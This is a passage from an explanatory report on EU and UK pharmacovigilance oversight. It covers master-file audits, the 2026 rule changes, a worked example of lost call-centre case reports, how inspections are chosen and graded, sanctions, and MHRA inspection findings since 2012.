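"Risk-based" means the company spends more effort where a failure is more likely or would do more harm. A new contractor that handles thousands of serious cases would need an early audit, while an established office that receives four reports a year could wait. The Regulation does not set a fixed interval between audits, so a company has to be able to defend the interval it chooses.

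After each audit, the auditors send a written report to the managers responsible for the area. If they find a serious problem, the company must write a corrective and preventive action plan to fix the failure and stop it recurring, and carry out follow-up audits where necessary. The Directive also requires the company to place a note of the main findings in the master file. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft, the main findings are those that meet the EU criteria for "major" or "critical", and the note should include a summary of the planned action and its deadlines. The company can remove the note only after fully carrying out the action.

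The annex still lists the audit after the note is removed. EMA proposed a list going back ten years, but the final guidance reduced this to five.

The note rule is unusual in making companies record their own serious failures in a document they know inspectors will read. This helps inspectors, but it may tempt companies to argue for a lower grade when their auditors find a problem. An inspector who sees five years of audits with no major findings might reasonably wonder whether the system is very good or the audits were too lenient.

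### What changed in February 2026

The European Commission's 2025 amendments shortened one part of the file and tightened the rules on contractors. The table compares the original Regulation with the rules that have applied since 12 February 2026.

| Subject | Original 2012 rule | Rule since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations from procedures | The company records any deviation in the file until it has resolved it | The company records major or critical deviations, with their impact and management, until it has resolved them |
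| Contract terms | The company lists its subcontracts | Contracts must also cover roles, any exchange of safety data, audit and inspection arrangements, and the contractor's agreement to both |
| Further subcontracting | No specific rule | The contractor needs the company's written consent |
| Scope of audits | Regular risk-based audits of the quality system | Audits must, alone or together, cover all pharmacovigilance activities over a defined period and check them against the company's procedures |
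| Audits of contractors | The company remains responsible for the quality of the work | The company, or someone acting for it, must audit contractors according to the risk of their work |

Subcontracts need terms equivalent to those in the original contract. This applies, for example, if a company hires a call centre and the call centre hires a second firm to answer the telephone at night. Without the consent rule, the company might not know that the second firm existed.

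The change to deviations is probably sensible. Under the old wording, a company that filed a training certificate two days late technically had to record a deviation in the master file. Hundreds of such entries could make an important one hard to find. *Adapting to Change Key Compliance Risks Under the Revised EU Pharmacovigilance Rules*, a briefing for drug companies by the law firm Sidley, calls the change "helpful".

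The amending regulation does give companies more discretion, though, because it doesn't define "major" or "critical" and the company makes the first judgement. A deviation that the company grades as minor stays out of the master file, although the company should still have a record of it elsewhere. An inspector who reads only the master file would not know that the company had made a judgement.

According to Sidley, the contractor rules also leave unclear which outside firms count as subcontractors, whether a company must audit every one directly, and how far it can delegate those audits. A call centre that records suspected reactions is easy to classify, but a firm that only rents out the servers for the safety database is harder. Some service providers may resist direct audits. A large hosting firm with thousands of customers, for example, may not want each of them to send auditors.

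### A broken feed from a call centre

Marta's company pays a call centre to answer patients' questions. When a caller mentions a possible reaction, the operator ticks a box, and the call centre's software sends the record to the company's safety database overnight.

On the night of 2 March 2026, the call centre updates the software. From then on, if a caller reports a reaction and also complains about the packaging, the record goes only to the packaging complaints team. No error message appears and the other records keep arriving, so nobody notices.

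On 1 April, an analyst does the monthly reconciliation. The call centre recorded 212 calls with a possible reaction in March, but the database received only 172. The company finds the missing 40 in the packaging team's queue. All 40 are valid case reports, and 24 are serious. The 15-day deadline has passed for 14 of the serious cases. Staff work over the weekend and send the other 10 in time, along with the 16 non-serious cases, which have a 90-day limit.

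#### The deviation record

Marta's team grades the failure as major because the company lost serious cases for a month and sent 14 of them late. The company must therefore describe the failure in the main text of the master file, including which procedure failed and when, how many cases it affected, and what the company is doing about it.

The corrective action is to repair the transfer and submit the missing cases. The preventive action is to compare the two totals daily instead of monthly and to make the call centre test the transfer before it installs another update. The entry stays in the file until the company has resolved the problem. According to Kulkarni, inspectors expect the change log to show when a company adds, amends and removes such entries, so an inspector who visits in 2028 should still be able to find out that this entry existed.

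If the team had graded the failure as minor, perhaps because nobody was harmed, it would not have appeared in the file under the 2026 rules. The inspector would then have to find it in the company's internal deviation system or the performance figures.

#### The performance annex

Before the reconciliation, the company knew of 96 serious cases from March, 95 of which it had reported on time. After it found the missing 24, the monthly rate looked very different:

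$$\frac{95}{96} \approx 99.0\% \qquad\qquad \frac{95+10}{96+24} = 87.5\%$$

The company calculated the first figure honestly from incomplete data. It has to correct the figure and should explain the correction. Otherwise, an inspector who compares two versions of the annex may suspect that someone has been adjusting the numbers.

Suppose that in the other eleven months of the year the company handled 1,080 serious cases and sent nine late. Its annual total is then 24 late cases out of 1,200, or 98% on time, as in the earlier calculation. If the company showed only the annual rate, it would appear to have met its 97% target comfortably. A monthly graph would show the fall in March, and figures for each source would show that it came from the call centre.

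#### The audit plan

The company had planned to audit the call centre in 2028. The failure shows that the risk was higher than it had assumed, so it moves the audit to June 2026 and adds software changes to the scope. The analyst who found the missing cases can explain what happened but cannot act as auditor, because the audit has to cover the reconciliation. The new date appears in the audit annex, and the company may schedule a follow-up audit to check whether the daily comparison takes place.

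In June the auditors discover that the call centre has passed the software work to another firm without telling anyone. If that firm's work counts as a pharmacovigilance task, the call centre needed written consent. Sidley's question about who counts as a subcontractor would matter here. The company could avoid the argument by using a contract that requires consent for all such work.

An inspector could now check the file's deviation record, performance annex and audit plan against one another. If the deviation record described a month of lost cases but the annex still showed 99% for March, or the plan still scheduled the audit for 2028, the inspector would know to start by asking about that discrepancy.

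### What inspectors and companies complain about

The file in this example is better than many real ones seem to have been in the early years. By 2014, inspectors at the MHRA and at Germany's Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices had identified several common gaps. Kulkarni, who collected their feedback, worked for a consultancy that helps companies with these requirements. The account is therefore second-hand and comes from a firm with a commercial interest, but the complaints are specific enough to be useful.

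Some files lacked required information, such as proof that the QPPV had registered with EudraVigilance, details of the back-up, or a complete list of the countries where a product was on sale. Others had the required sections but too little detail in them. Companies listed their procedures without describing the processes, and wrote change-log entries such as "major update" to the section on the QPPV without saying what had changed. Some gave only a reference to the audit report, when inspectors also wanted a short summary of each significant finding, with dates.

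Kulkarni partly blames the guidance, which set no clear upper or lower limit on detail. Companies did not want to spend time on information nobody needed, and inspectors often found the resulting files too thin. Companies that misjudged the level of detail received more document requests during the inspection. Lough (2026) writes in *How to Master the Pharmacovigilance System Master File for Inspection Readiness* that inspectors commonly read a deficient file as evidence of weak governance across the system.

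Seven years after Kulkarni's article, companies were still asking how much detail to include in the master file. In July 2021, PIPA asked its members what they wanted from a guidance document. It received 50 responses, 47 of them from people who helped to develop or maintain their company's master file. Hall reports that respondents also wanted to know what belonged in the main text and what in the annexes, and how often to update the file.

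PIPA asked what the guidance should cover, and 49 people answered. Of these, 23 wanted general advice, such as how to manage annexes. Another 17 wanted help with the separate UK file that followed Brexit, and nine wanted to know which parts could be identical for every country. Fifteen respondents said their greatest challenge was getting information from other departments and collecting data from many people. Their companies managed anywhere from one file to more than ten.

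The sample was small, and members who found the file difficult may have been more likely to respond. PIPA designed the survey to plan its guidance and did not ask whether the file had improved anyone's monitoring. The responses are reasonable evidence of what file managers struggle with, but they give very little indication of how common each problem is across the industry.

### Does the file describe the system or replace it?

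The answer about other departments raises a more serious objection. If the person who writes the master file has to chase the database team, the contractor managers and the auditors for information, the people doing the work may not use the file themselves. It could become a document that one team produces for inspectors while everyone else works slightly differently from how it describes.

The German template shows how this might happen. Its section on the QPPV includes a ready-made "proof of sufficient authority", with statements that the QPPV can trigger an audit and get information from the database at any time. These statements closely follow EMA's guidance. A company could leave them unchanged, add its QPPV's name and have a section that appears to meet the requirement, even if the QPPV has never managed to trigger an audit. In the template, the trade association does tell companies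 to adapt parts of the text and check whether certain information exists. PIPA decided not to offer its members a template because pharmacovigilance systems differ so much that one would be too restrictive.

The file's size makes the problem worse. *Globalizing the Pharmacovigilance System Master File* (Lavery, Emmott and colleagues) refers to full files with "thousands of pages" and describes producing them as a largely manual, administrative task. Manual copying creates errors, and a QPPV checking whether the call centre is working will probably open a dashboard or telephone someone rather than search a file that long.

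Lavery and colleagues work for large drug companies and belong to an informal industry group that has discussed the file since 2017. They have an interest in less paperwork, so it is notable that they defend the file's basic purpose. In their experience, a good file gives the QPPV and auditors a central source of information, helps inspectors decide where to look and may save time on site. They offer no measurements, but the claim is plausible, since an inspector who already knows which contractor handles which product doesn't have to find out during the visit.

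The objection is strongest against the parts of the file that consist of assurances, because anyone can write that the QPPV has sufficient authority. It is weaker against dated lists and figures, which are hard to get right without doing some of the underlying work. To correct the March figure, someone at Marta's company had to count the calls, find the missing cases and admit that 14 were late. A company could falsify those numbers, but it would then need matching records at the call centre and in EudraVigilance, where EMA can see when each report arrived.

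A shorter master file might well be better if the company cut the assurances and kept the evidence. The 2025 amendment on deviations moves in this direction, but it relies on companies to grade their own failures honestly.

### One file for the whole world

Much of the burden now comes from outside the EU. The Arab states, the UK, several African countries and China have adopted the master file or something like it, often with their own formats for charts, product lists and performance figures. Even within the EU, according to Hall, the French regulator requires an addendum if a company's file doesn't give enough detail about its French operations. Companies tend to adapt the EU file into local versions, so one change to the safety database may require edits to ten documents.

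Lavery and colleagues propose a modular file that every regulator would accept. It would have one main description of the company's global system, global annexes with operational and compliance details, and local annexes where a country needs them. For licence applications, companies would submit a standard summary signed by the local QPPV. Regulators would receive the full file only when preparing an inspection or exercising oversight, perhaps within seven calendar days of asking. The EU already does something close to this.

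The proposal would probably reduce copying errors. If the company changed its database, it would only have to correct one description, and an inspector in Ghana would read the same account as an inspector in Germany. Regulators could also compare their findings more easily.

But some of the local detail serves a purpose. The French addendum exists because a global description can leave out how reports from French patients reach the company, and a global summary would not show a breakdown in one country's reporting. Regulators that currently receive the full file with a licence application would also lose a chance to find weaknesses before the medicine goes on sale, and would have to rely on the company's signed summary until they had the time and staff to inspect.

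Harmonisation would help less with the difficulty that 15 of PIPA's respondents put first. A company with one global file would still have to get accurate information from the call centre, the database team and the auditors, and a mistake in that file would reach every regulator at once.

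## How inspections are chosen, carried out and enforced

National authorities carry out pharmacovigilance inspections in the EU, and EMA coordinates them. Inspectors may examine a company's premises, records and master file, and those of any firm it employs for safety work.

Most of the guidance is in EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module III* (2014). EMA and HMA revised it in 2026. The changes RAPS describes concern subcontractors, remote inspections and inspections before approval, so the rest of the 2014 text probably still reflects current practice.

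### Which country inspects

If a company has an EU-wide licence, the authority of the country where it keeps its master file checks its monitoring on behalf of the whole EU. This authority is called the supervisory authority. A company whose main safety office and QPPV are in different countries can keep the file in either, so it has some influence over who inspects it and might move the file to avoid a strict inspectorate. EMA's *Union procedure on the coordination of EU pharmacovigilance inspections* (2014) advises treating frequent moves as a possible reason for a special inspection.

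Each country that licenses a medicine nationally is responsible for inspecting the company. If a company has licences in 12 countries, 12 inspectorates could examine the same safety database. To avoid this, authorities share their plans and results through EMA. Other countries can rely on the supervisory authority's results for every medicine that the same system covers, and concentrate on local matters, such as whether the company's office in Ljubljana forwards the reports it receives.

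The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), the EMA committee that assesses medicines for EU-wide licences, can also request an inspection, for example because a company runs its safety database from India or because PRAC wants inspectors to return after a bad result. National inspectors still carry out these inspections, and the supervisory authority normally coordinates them. According to EMA's *Inspections and compliance*, over 90% of pharmacovigilance inspections take place under national programmes rather than at CHMP's request.

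### How authorities decide whom to visit

In 2014, EMA wanted inspectors to visit every company with an EU-wide licence at least once every four years. It now describes the programme as a three-year cycle. Within the cycle, authorities assess risk to decide which companies to visit first.

Some of the risk factors concern the medicines. A company gets higher priority for inspection if many people take its products, if patients have few alternatives, or if regulators have required extra safety studies. Other factors concern the company's record, such as poor results in an earlier inspection or no earlier inspection. Many of the rest are recent changes, including a merger or a new QPPV, safety database or contractor.

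Suppose one company sells a single old antacid, passed its last inspection and has had the same QPPV for eight years. Another has just bought 30 medicines, moved their case reports into a new database and outsourced its telephone line. Inspectors would probably visit the second company first, even if nobody had complained about it, because each of those changes could cause it to lose reports.

This approach depends on what authorities already know. A company that loses half its case reports may look safe because authorities see fewer cases. EMA's procedure partly addresses this by allowing a random element in the selection, so a company with no visible warning signs may still be inspected.

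The UK uses similar risk factors. The MHRA plans its inspections using the risk-based approach in Module III and takes EMA's programme into account, according to its *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2017–18.

### Types of inspection

Routine inspections are part of the regular programme and do not require a specific suspicion. Inspectors usually examine the whole monitoring system and use a few medicines as examples.

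Authorities carry out "for-cause" inspections when something has gone wrong or may have. Possible triggers include late or missing case reports, failure to answer a regulator's questions, and overdue corrective actions. A company can also trigger an inspection by telling the public about a safety concern without telling regulators at the same time, or by withdrawing a medicine without notice. Complaints can lead to an inspection too, including, potentially, one from a worried employee.

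The authority announces most inspections in advance, which gives the company time to make the right people available. It can arrive unannounced or at short notice if a warning would defeat the purpose of the inspection or if there is an urgent safety problem.

Inspectors can also work remotely, interviewing staff by video and examining the database online. The 2014 guidance suggested this for sites outside the EU and for emergencies such as a pandemic. Under the 2026 revision, RAPS reports, the inspectorate decides case by case whether a remote inspection can give an adequate overview of the system. Remote inspection saves travel, but it probably gives the company more control over what inspectors see, since they can't easily stop at a call handler's desk and ask what happens when a caller mentions jaundice. If they find a problem that needs a closer look, they can follow up with a visit.

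Authorities don't routinely inspect before a medicine gets an EU-wide licence, but they may if the applicant has never run a monitoring system in the EU or has a poor record. A bad result can lead to refusal, conditions on the licence or an early inspection after approval.

A re-inspection checks whether the company has fixed earlier problems and what has changed since the last visit.

### An inspection of Marta's company

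Suppose Marta's company has an EU-wide licence for the blood-pressure tablet and keeps its master file in Lisbon. In January 2028, the Portuguese authority announces a routine inspection for early March.

#### Before the visit

The inspectors ask for the master file and other documents. ECA Academy's *List of Documents Needed during GVP Inspections* reproduces EMA's standard requests, which include an organisation chart, procedures, figures on reporting deadlines and a list of studies.

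The inspectors compare the file with EMA's data on how punctually the company has reported cases. They notice the call-centre failure of March 2026 in the change log and add the call centre to the list of sites. They choose two example products. One is the blood-pressure tablet, because of the liver cases. The other is an antibiotic that the company bought in 2025, because old case reports can disappear when a medicine changes owner.

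#### Tracing the cases

On the first morning, the inspectors take 20 reports from the call centre's records and look for each one in the safety database, which can reveal lost reports. They check the date the operator took the call, whether a physician agreed that the case was serious, how staff coded the reaction, and when the report reached EudraVigilance. They then trace several cases from EudraVigilance back to the original calls, which can reveal wrong dates or a diagnosis that someone changed to a milder one.

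The sample is small. If the call centre were losing 5% of its reports at random, the chance that 20 randomly chosen reports would include at least one lost report is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The inspectors would need about 60 reports to raise this to 95%. They can improve their odds by looking where losses are likely, such as among calls that also mention damaged packaging. The checklist in EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Report*, the template that inspectors fill in, includes comparing the complaints database with the safety database, which would have exposed the 2026 failure.

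#### Interviews and the closing meeting

The inspectors interview call handlers, database staff, the safety physician and Marta. Under EMA's guidance, they should examine whether the QPPV has access to performance figures and audit reports and can act to improve compliance. They might ask Marta when she learned that the contractor was sending cases late, what she changed, and how her managers responded when she asked for more staff. If she had to ask someone else for last month's figures, the inspectors would have reason to doubt the master file's description of her authority.

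At the closing meeting, the inspectors go through their findings, and everyone present signs an attendance record. The written report comes later, and for inspections that the CHMP requests, EMA's procedure allows the lead inspector about 70 days to prepare it.

### Critical, major and minor findings

EMA's template defines the three grades. The examples in the table are invented findings at Marta's company.

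| Grade | Official definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A deficiency that harms patients' rights, safety or well-being, poses a potential risk to public health, or is a serious violation of legislation and guidelines | Managers agreed that the leaflet needed a liver warning but waited 14 months to apply for it |
| Major | A deficiency that could potentially harm patients' rights, safety or well-being, could potentially pose a risk to public health, or is a violation of legislation and guidelines | Staff stopped the daily comparison of call-centre and database totals after three months, though no reports have gone missing since |
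| Minor | A deficiency that would not be expected to do either kind of harm | The organisation chart still shows a manager who left last month |

Inspectors can also add comments, which suggest improvements without recording a failure.

The definitions leave a lot to judgement. A finding is critical if it involves a "potential risk" to public health but only major if it "could potentially pose a risk", and it is hard to see much difference between the two. Read literally, the definitions also make any breach of the law at least major, because the definition of a minor finding doesn't mention violations. Inspectors evidently don't apply them that way, since the template has a space under each minor finding for the relevant legal provision.

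EMA's *Union procedure on the follow-up of pharmacovigilance inspections* (2020) gives examples of critical findings, including failing to evaluate a signal that may change a medicine's balance of benefits and risks, and failing to act once an assessment has shown a new risk. The delayed liver warning fits the second example.

A report with few findings doesn't mean that the whole company is compliant. EMA warns in the template that the report is "not to be taken as implying a satisfactory state of affairs" in anything the inspectors did not examine.

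### The corrective plan and the return visit

The company normally has 30 working days to respond. For each finding, it must identify the root cause, assess how far the problem extends, and give dates for the corrective and preventive actions. It can dispute a finding, but the inspectors should then ask for supporting documents.

Saying that staff have been reminded would be a weak answer to the abandoned comparison, because the inspectors would want to know why people stopped doing it. Perhaps the one analyst who did the work left and nobody reassigned it. A better plan would automate the comparison, name a deputy and go back through every day since the work stopped to look for missing cases.

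The inspectors normally have another 30 working days to assess the plan. Once they accept it, they can close the inspection, even if the company has not finished the work. They can ask for progress reports, and the company must tell them promptly if the dates for addressing critical or major findings change.

EMA recommends considering a return visit within 12 to 18 months after critical findings, and within 24 to 36 months after significant major ones. If the report takes 70 days and both sides use their full time, the inspection closes about five months after the visit. Inspectors might therefore not confirm in person that the company has fixed a critical failure until 17 to 23 months after they found it. They can order urgent product changes sooner, but this is a long time to rely mainly on documents from a company that has just failed an inspection. If they return and find that the company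 has not done what it promised and has no good reason, they can record a new critical finding.

Some findings also go to PRAC, for example when a company has failed to report many cases. The committee then needs to know how much the missing reports matter. Forty missing reports might change its view of a medicine with 200 known cases, but would matter less for one with 100,000 unless they described a new kind of reaction.

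### What authorities can do to a company

Most failures lead only to the corrective plan and perhaps a meeting with the regulator. If that isn't enough, the authority can send a formal warning or infringement notice with deadlines. It can also tell other regulators about the failures. EMA's guidance allows authorities to consider publishing a list of companies with serious or persistent failures.

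Stronger measures affect the company's products. Authorities can restrict a medicine's use, recall packs that lack an important warning, or suspend or revoke the licence. They can also delay approval of the company's new medicines until it has corrected the problem. National law may provide for fines or for criminal prosecution that could lead to imprisonment. Authorities choose sanctions case by case, depending on the possible effect on public health. The guidance does not set a particular sanction for each grade of finding.

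Suspending a medicine is an awkward punishment for poor monitoring. If the blood-pressure tablet works well and thousands of patients depend on it, suspension could hurt them more than it hurts the company. Managers know this, so the threat may not worry them much. Delaying a new product is often a more credible threat because it costs the company money without interrupting anyone's current treatment, although patients who need the new medicine must wait longer for it.

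Fines avoid this problem. Commission Regulation (EC) No 658/2007 allows the European Commission to fine companies that intentionally or negligently breach certain duties connected with an EU-wide licence, including pharmacovigilance duties. EMA investigates, and the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. The table shows the maximum fines and what they would be for Marta's company if it had annual EU sales of €400 million.

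| Penalty | Ceiling | Marta's company |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for the breach | 5% of EU turnover in the previous business year | €20 million |
| Daily payment until the breach ends | 2.5% of average daily EU turnover | About €27,400 a day |
| Fine for failing to cooperate with the investigation | 0.5% of EU turnover in the previous business year | €2 million |
| Daily payment until the company cooperates | 0.5% of average daily EU turnover | About €5,500 a day |

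These sums are large enough to concern a company's board, but the Commission appears never to have imposed a fine under the Regulation since it was adopted in 2007. Its best-known case, against Roche, ended without one. National authorities can impose their own penalties, but there appears to be no public EU-wide count of them. The cost and embarrassment of a bad inspection probably influence companies more than the Commission's power to fine them.

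### Costs and duplicate questionnaires

Companies pay a fee for inspections that the CHMP requests. If the site is outside the European Economic Area, they also pay for the inspectors' travel and accommodation, according to EMA's *Guidance for applicants/MAHs involved in GMP, GCP and GVP inspections* (2022). Small and medium-sized companies may get a reduction. Fees for national inspections depend on the country.

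Inspection planning also creates work for companies, because some authorities send them questionnaires to help assess risk, and each authority writes its own. *Inspection Risk-Based Questionnaires* (2021), a position paper from the trade association Medicines for Europe, examines 140 questions from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia. The association estimated that authorities could already find the answers to 111 (79%) in the master file or other data available to them, including 72 (51%) in the master file alone. The questionnaires also covered different periods, so a company often could not reuse its answers.

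Medicines for Europe represents companies that have to fill in these forms, and it did the matching itself. Its complaint is still reasonable, because an authority shouldn't need to ask how many medicines it has licensed to a company. But some of the other 29 questions are useful. For example, Slovenia asked whether companies had contracts with wholesalers that did not require the exchange of safety information. Such contracts could cause reports to be lost without any trace in the master file.

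The association proposes that authorities either use a common questionnaire or request every company's master file and take the answers from there. The questionnaire seems better because an inspectorate comparing 300 companies can sort their answers in a spreadsheet, but it probably can't read 300 files that may each run to thousands of pages.

### Secrecy and the number of inspectors

EMA keeps the inspection programme confidential. *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (EMA, 2025) gives totals and common types of finding but does not name the companies. Access to an individual inspection report depends on national freedom-of-information law, and the authority may remove parts of the report before releasing it.

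Some secrecy is justified because inspection reports can contain commercial information and patients' data. But doctors then can't find out which companies monitor their medicines badly, and other companies can't easily learn from a failure. This matters most with contractors. If Marta's call centre works for nine other companies, the same software fault may have lost their reports too. EMA wants inspectors to remind contractors that they may need to tell other affected clients, which leaves much of the job of warning them to the firm that made the mistake.

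It is also hard to judge whether Europe has enough inspectors, because there appears to be no published count of them. EMA's coordination procedure calls for sufficient resources and at least one adequately qualified inspector in each member state. One person could not inspect many companies in a year. The MHRA measures its effort in inspector-days, so two inspectors who spend three days at a company use six, not counting preparation, the report and the review of the corrective plan. EMA's procedure also provides for telling the CHMP when no inspectors are available for an inspection it has requested. The EU inspectors' working group held no training course in 2024.

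*Pharmacovigilance unravelled* (2024), the MHRA's account of a symposium held that year, describes a pilot of remote compliance assessments intended to save inspectors' time by reducing the burden of re-inspections.

### Inspecting AI in drug safety

As companies use AI in drug-safety work, inspectorates need the right expertise as well as enough inspectors. In an MHRA poll of delegates at the same symposium, 27% of respondents said their organisations already used AI or machine learning for pharmacovigilance, and another 44% said theirs were exploring or developing it. These figures are rough, because the most interested companies may have been the most likely to answer and several delegates could have come from one company. At the time, MHRA inspectors had not inspected an AI system used in pharmacovigilance.

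European inspectors seem to have started examining such systems since then. The programme for a February 2026 industry conference, European Drug Safety & AI 2026, advertised a talk on what 2025 inspections by EMA and the Austrian regulator AGES revealed about scrutiny of AI in case processing, signal detection and literature searches. The blurb is weak evidence and gives no findings. The MHRA does not appear to have announced whether its inspectors have now examined such a system.

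Inspectors already have the legal power to ask for proof that any computer system used for safety monitoring is fit for purpose, and to trace cases through it in the usual way. If Marta's company used a language model to decide which calls described a suspected reaction, inspectors could take 200 recorded calls, have a physician classify them, and count how many reactions the model missed. They would also need to know which version of the model the company was using on each date, because otherwise they might test a system that had changed since it handled the calls.

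## What inspectors have found

In 2024, national inspectors carried out ten inspections at the request of EMA's human medicines committee. They recorded no critical findings, 29 major ones and 58 minor ones, an average of almost nine per inspection. EMA counts 59 inspections that year of companies with EU-wide licences for human medicines. National authorities carried out the other 49 under their own programmes, and EMA's annual breakdown of findings doesn't include the results of those 49 inspections.

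Of the 87 findings, 22 concerned the handling and reporting of adverse reactions, more than any other subject, and 12 of these were major. Some companies submitted case reports badly or did not follow them up. Others coded reactions wrongly, searched the medical literature poorly, or failed to collect all their reports at a single point in the EU, as the law has required since 1993. Quality systems and master files were the next most common subjects.

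Of the 59 inspections, 52 took place at the site where the company's QPPV or master file was located, and only six at a contractor, licensing partner or affiliate. Inspectors can examine a contractor's work from the company's office, but many of the worst failures in British inspections began at an outside firm.

### British inspections since 2012

The MHRA has published a longer and more detailed record. Its *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present* collects annual reports, each covering April to March. In January 2026, the newest report on the page was still the one for 2021–22.

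The table starts with the year the EU's reformed rules took effect. Two trade-press summaries, *MHRA Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report Published* and *Pharmacovigilance Inspections Report*, supply the figures for 2014–15 and 2020–21. The last row comes from *A Deeper Dive into the MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice (GPvP) Inspection Metrics* (Ahmad, 2024), a consultant's article that draws on an MHRA symposium and gives no totals for major and minor findings.

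| Year | Inspections | Critical | Major | Minor | Critical findings per inspection | Inspections with a critical finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 55 | 18 | 162 | 121 | 0.33 | 13 |
| 2013–14 | 56 | 19 | 192 | 172 | 0.34 | 16 |
| 2014–15 | 48 | 27 | 169 | 155 | 0.56 | 17 |
| 2015–16 | 35 | 11 | 94 | 111 | 0.31 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 37 | 6 | 150 | 84 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 2017–18 | 22 | 4 | 89 | 69 | 0.18 | 3 |
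| 2018–19 | 18 | 4 | 78 | 38 | 0.22 | 3 |
| 2019–20 | 22 | 5 | 76 | 46 | 0.23 | 5 |
| 2020–21 | 37 | 5 | 59 | 76 | 0.14 | Not given |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 6 | 72 | 91 | 0.19 | 6 |
| 2022–23 | 17 | 4 | Not given | Not given | 0.24 | Not given |

(The findings for 2012–13 cover 54 of the 55 inspections. The MHRA called its lowest grade "other" in the first two years.)

The rate of critical findings fell from 0.56 per inspection in 2014–15 to 0.16 in 2016–17, but the improvement looks uneven. Almost all of the fall in the number of companies with critical findings happened between 2014–15 and 2015–16. The following year, the number of critical findings fell from 11 to six, but six inspections produced them in both years (last column), and major findings rose from 94 to 150.

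The MHRA took that earlier fall to mean that companies had largely fixed their worst problems by the time inspectors returned. This is plausible, because 54% of the 2015–16 inspections followed an earlier critical finding or a specific concern. A year later the MHRA was more cautious, and suggested that companies had fixed old problems or that compliance had improved generally, but also that it had made more routine visits. Only nine of the 37 inspections that year responded to a known problem.

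There has been no clear trend since. If one inspection in five produced a critical finding, a year with 22 inspections would have between two and seven of them about 90% of the time by chance alone. EMA's ten inspections without one are not very surprising either. At the UK rate for 2021–22, when six of 32 inspections had a critical finding, the chance of ten in a row without one is

$$\left(\frac{26}{32}\right)^{10} \approx 0.13$$

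The UK figures add up to 105 critical findings in the ten years to March 2022. The MHRA gives a total of 94 for that period, but it gave the same figure for March 2020, so it probably forgot to update the number.

Major findings are much more common. Inspectors recorded at least one major finding in 36 of the 37 inspections in 2016–17, and in every inspection in the following two years. So even a company with a qualified person, a master file and a quality system can expect inspectors to find something significantly wrong.

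### Leaflets without the new warning

Companies have most often received critical findings for failing to keep product information up to date. The MHRA put 44% of critical findings in this category in 2012–13 and 42% the following year. Typically, a company took far too long to apply for a new warning, or kept packing the old leaflet after the warning was approved.

UK companies have three to six months to put an approved leaflet into packs. In 2018–19, the MHRA found a company that had released a large number of batches with leaflets that were more than nine months out of date. Many of the leaflets omitted new warnings or serious side effects. A batch-release qualified person, who had the power to stop a shipment, had certified these batches but may not have known that the leaflet had changed.

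Three more companies received critical findings for out-of-date leaflets in 2019–20. In 2021–22, inspectors returned to a company that had already received such a finding and found that it was still packing out-of-date leaflets.

In these packaging cases, someone had noticed the risk and the regulator had approved the wording of the warning. Patients still didn't get it, because the company had not connected its safety work to its packaging line.

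### Signals nobody looked for

Failures in signal detection are less visible, because a company that doesn't look for new risks has no overdue warnings for an inspector to find. The MHRA (2015) reported seven critical findings on signals in 2014–15. Some companies had not looked for signals at all, some had left out part of their data, and some had taken far too long to evaluate the signals they found.

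Several companies had ignored earlier major findings. When some of them did the overdue work, they identified new signals and updated their product information. This is the best evidence in the MHRA's reports that an inspection finding corresponded to a real gap in what a company knew about its medicines. But the agency did not publish how many new signals there were or how serious they were, or estimate how much later the companies would have found them without an inspection.

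In 2017–18, the MHRA inspected a company that was not doing signal detection for a large proportion of its medicines on the UK market. A previous contractor had identified some safety signals, but nobody evaluated them further after the contractor left. The company also hadn't kept the contractor's monitoring records.

In 2016–17, the two companies that received critical findings on signals had both already received a critical finding on ongoing safety evaluation. One company was still leaving out accumulated case reports in its own global database. The other had dismissed a signal without adequate scientific or clinical justification.

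### Absent and bypassed qualified persons

Inspectors made two critical findings about the QPPV's responsibilities in 2012–13 and one in 2013–14, but the MHRA published no details of them. It described a later case in more detail.

In 2016–17, inspectors visited a company that had moved its safety work from one outside provider to another. During the move, it lost access to its records and written procedures. It did not have a QPPV permanently available. The first provider was still doing some of the work after its contract had ended, without oversight from the company. The company had never audited the system and had no plans to. It also failed to give inspectors the documents they asked for.

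The same year, inspectors made major findings against companies that gave their QPPVs too little support, particularly when the QPPV worked for an outside firm. One company acquired a significant number of licences and handed critical safety work to another provider without first telling its QPPV. EMA's guidance on acquisitions is meant to prevent this.

Weak oversight by QPPVs has contributed to other failures. In 2017–18, one company had not carried out the safety measures it had promised, and its QPPV was not adequately checking whether it had. In each of the next two years, inspectors found QPPVs who had not reviewed and signed off study protocols.

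Inspectors can evidently detect when a company lacks a QPPV or when its managers leave the QPPV out of important decisions. It is harder to tell from these cases how often a capable QPPV prevented a failure, because the MHRA does not publish a list of successes.

### Safeguards that companies promised

For some medicines, regulators require more than a warning in the leaflet. A company may have to train doctors, restrict which pharmacies can supply the product, or run a programme to prevent patients from taking it during pregnancy. The MHRA calls these "additional risk minimisation measures".

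One company had to make sure that pharmacies monitored their own compliance with such measures. In 2018–19, inspectors found that some pharmacies were not monitoring it, and that the company had no information on pharmacies accounting for about 15% of UK sales over two years. The company's annual reports, which the MHRA had been using to judge whether the measures worked, were therefore incomplete.

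In 2019–20, the MHRA found that another company had sold a medicine for more than two years without fully putting in place the educational materials it had agreed to provide. The materials were meant to warn patients and health professionals about important risks, including overdoses caused by medication errors. The company had a large share of the UK market for the medicine, and inspectors had already given it a critical finding for the same failure.

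In a case from 2017–18, faults in a company's electronic system made its reports to the MHRA inaccurate. The company learned about some of the problems but did not fully disclose them or investigate them properly.

Inspectors occasionally find a weakness before it can affect patients. In 2021–22, they inspected a company that sold one medicine under a pregnancy prevention programme and was preparing to launch a related medicine. The existing programme had significant failures, which the company blamed on a lack of resources. The company planned to use much the same system for the new product, and inspectors concluded that it might lack the capacity for the extra work.

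Poor data can also lead regulators to make decisions on a false basis. That year, inspectors visiting a site in a safety study found that it had not been using a data collection tool the protocol required. The company had not checked whether other UK sites were using it. It had already sent PRAC an interim report that did not make the problem clear, and a decision to end the study had followed.

### Failures the companies already knew about

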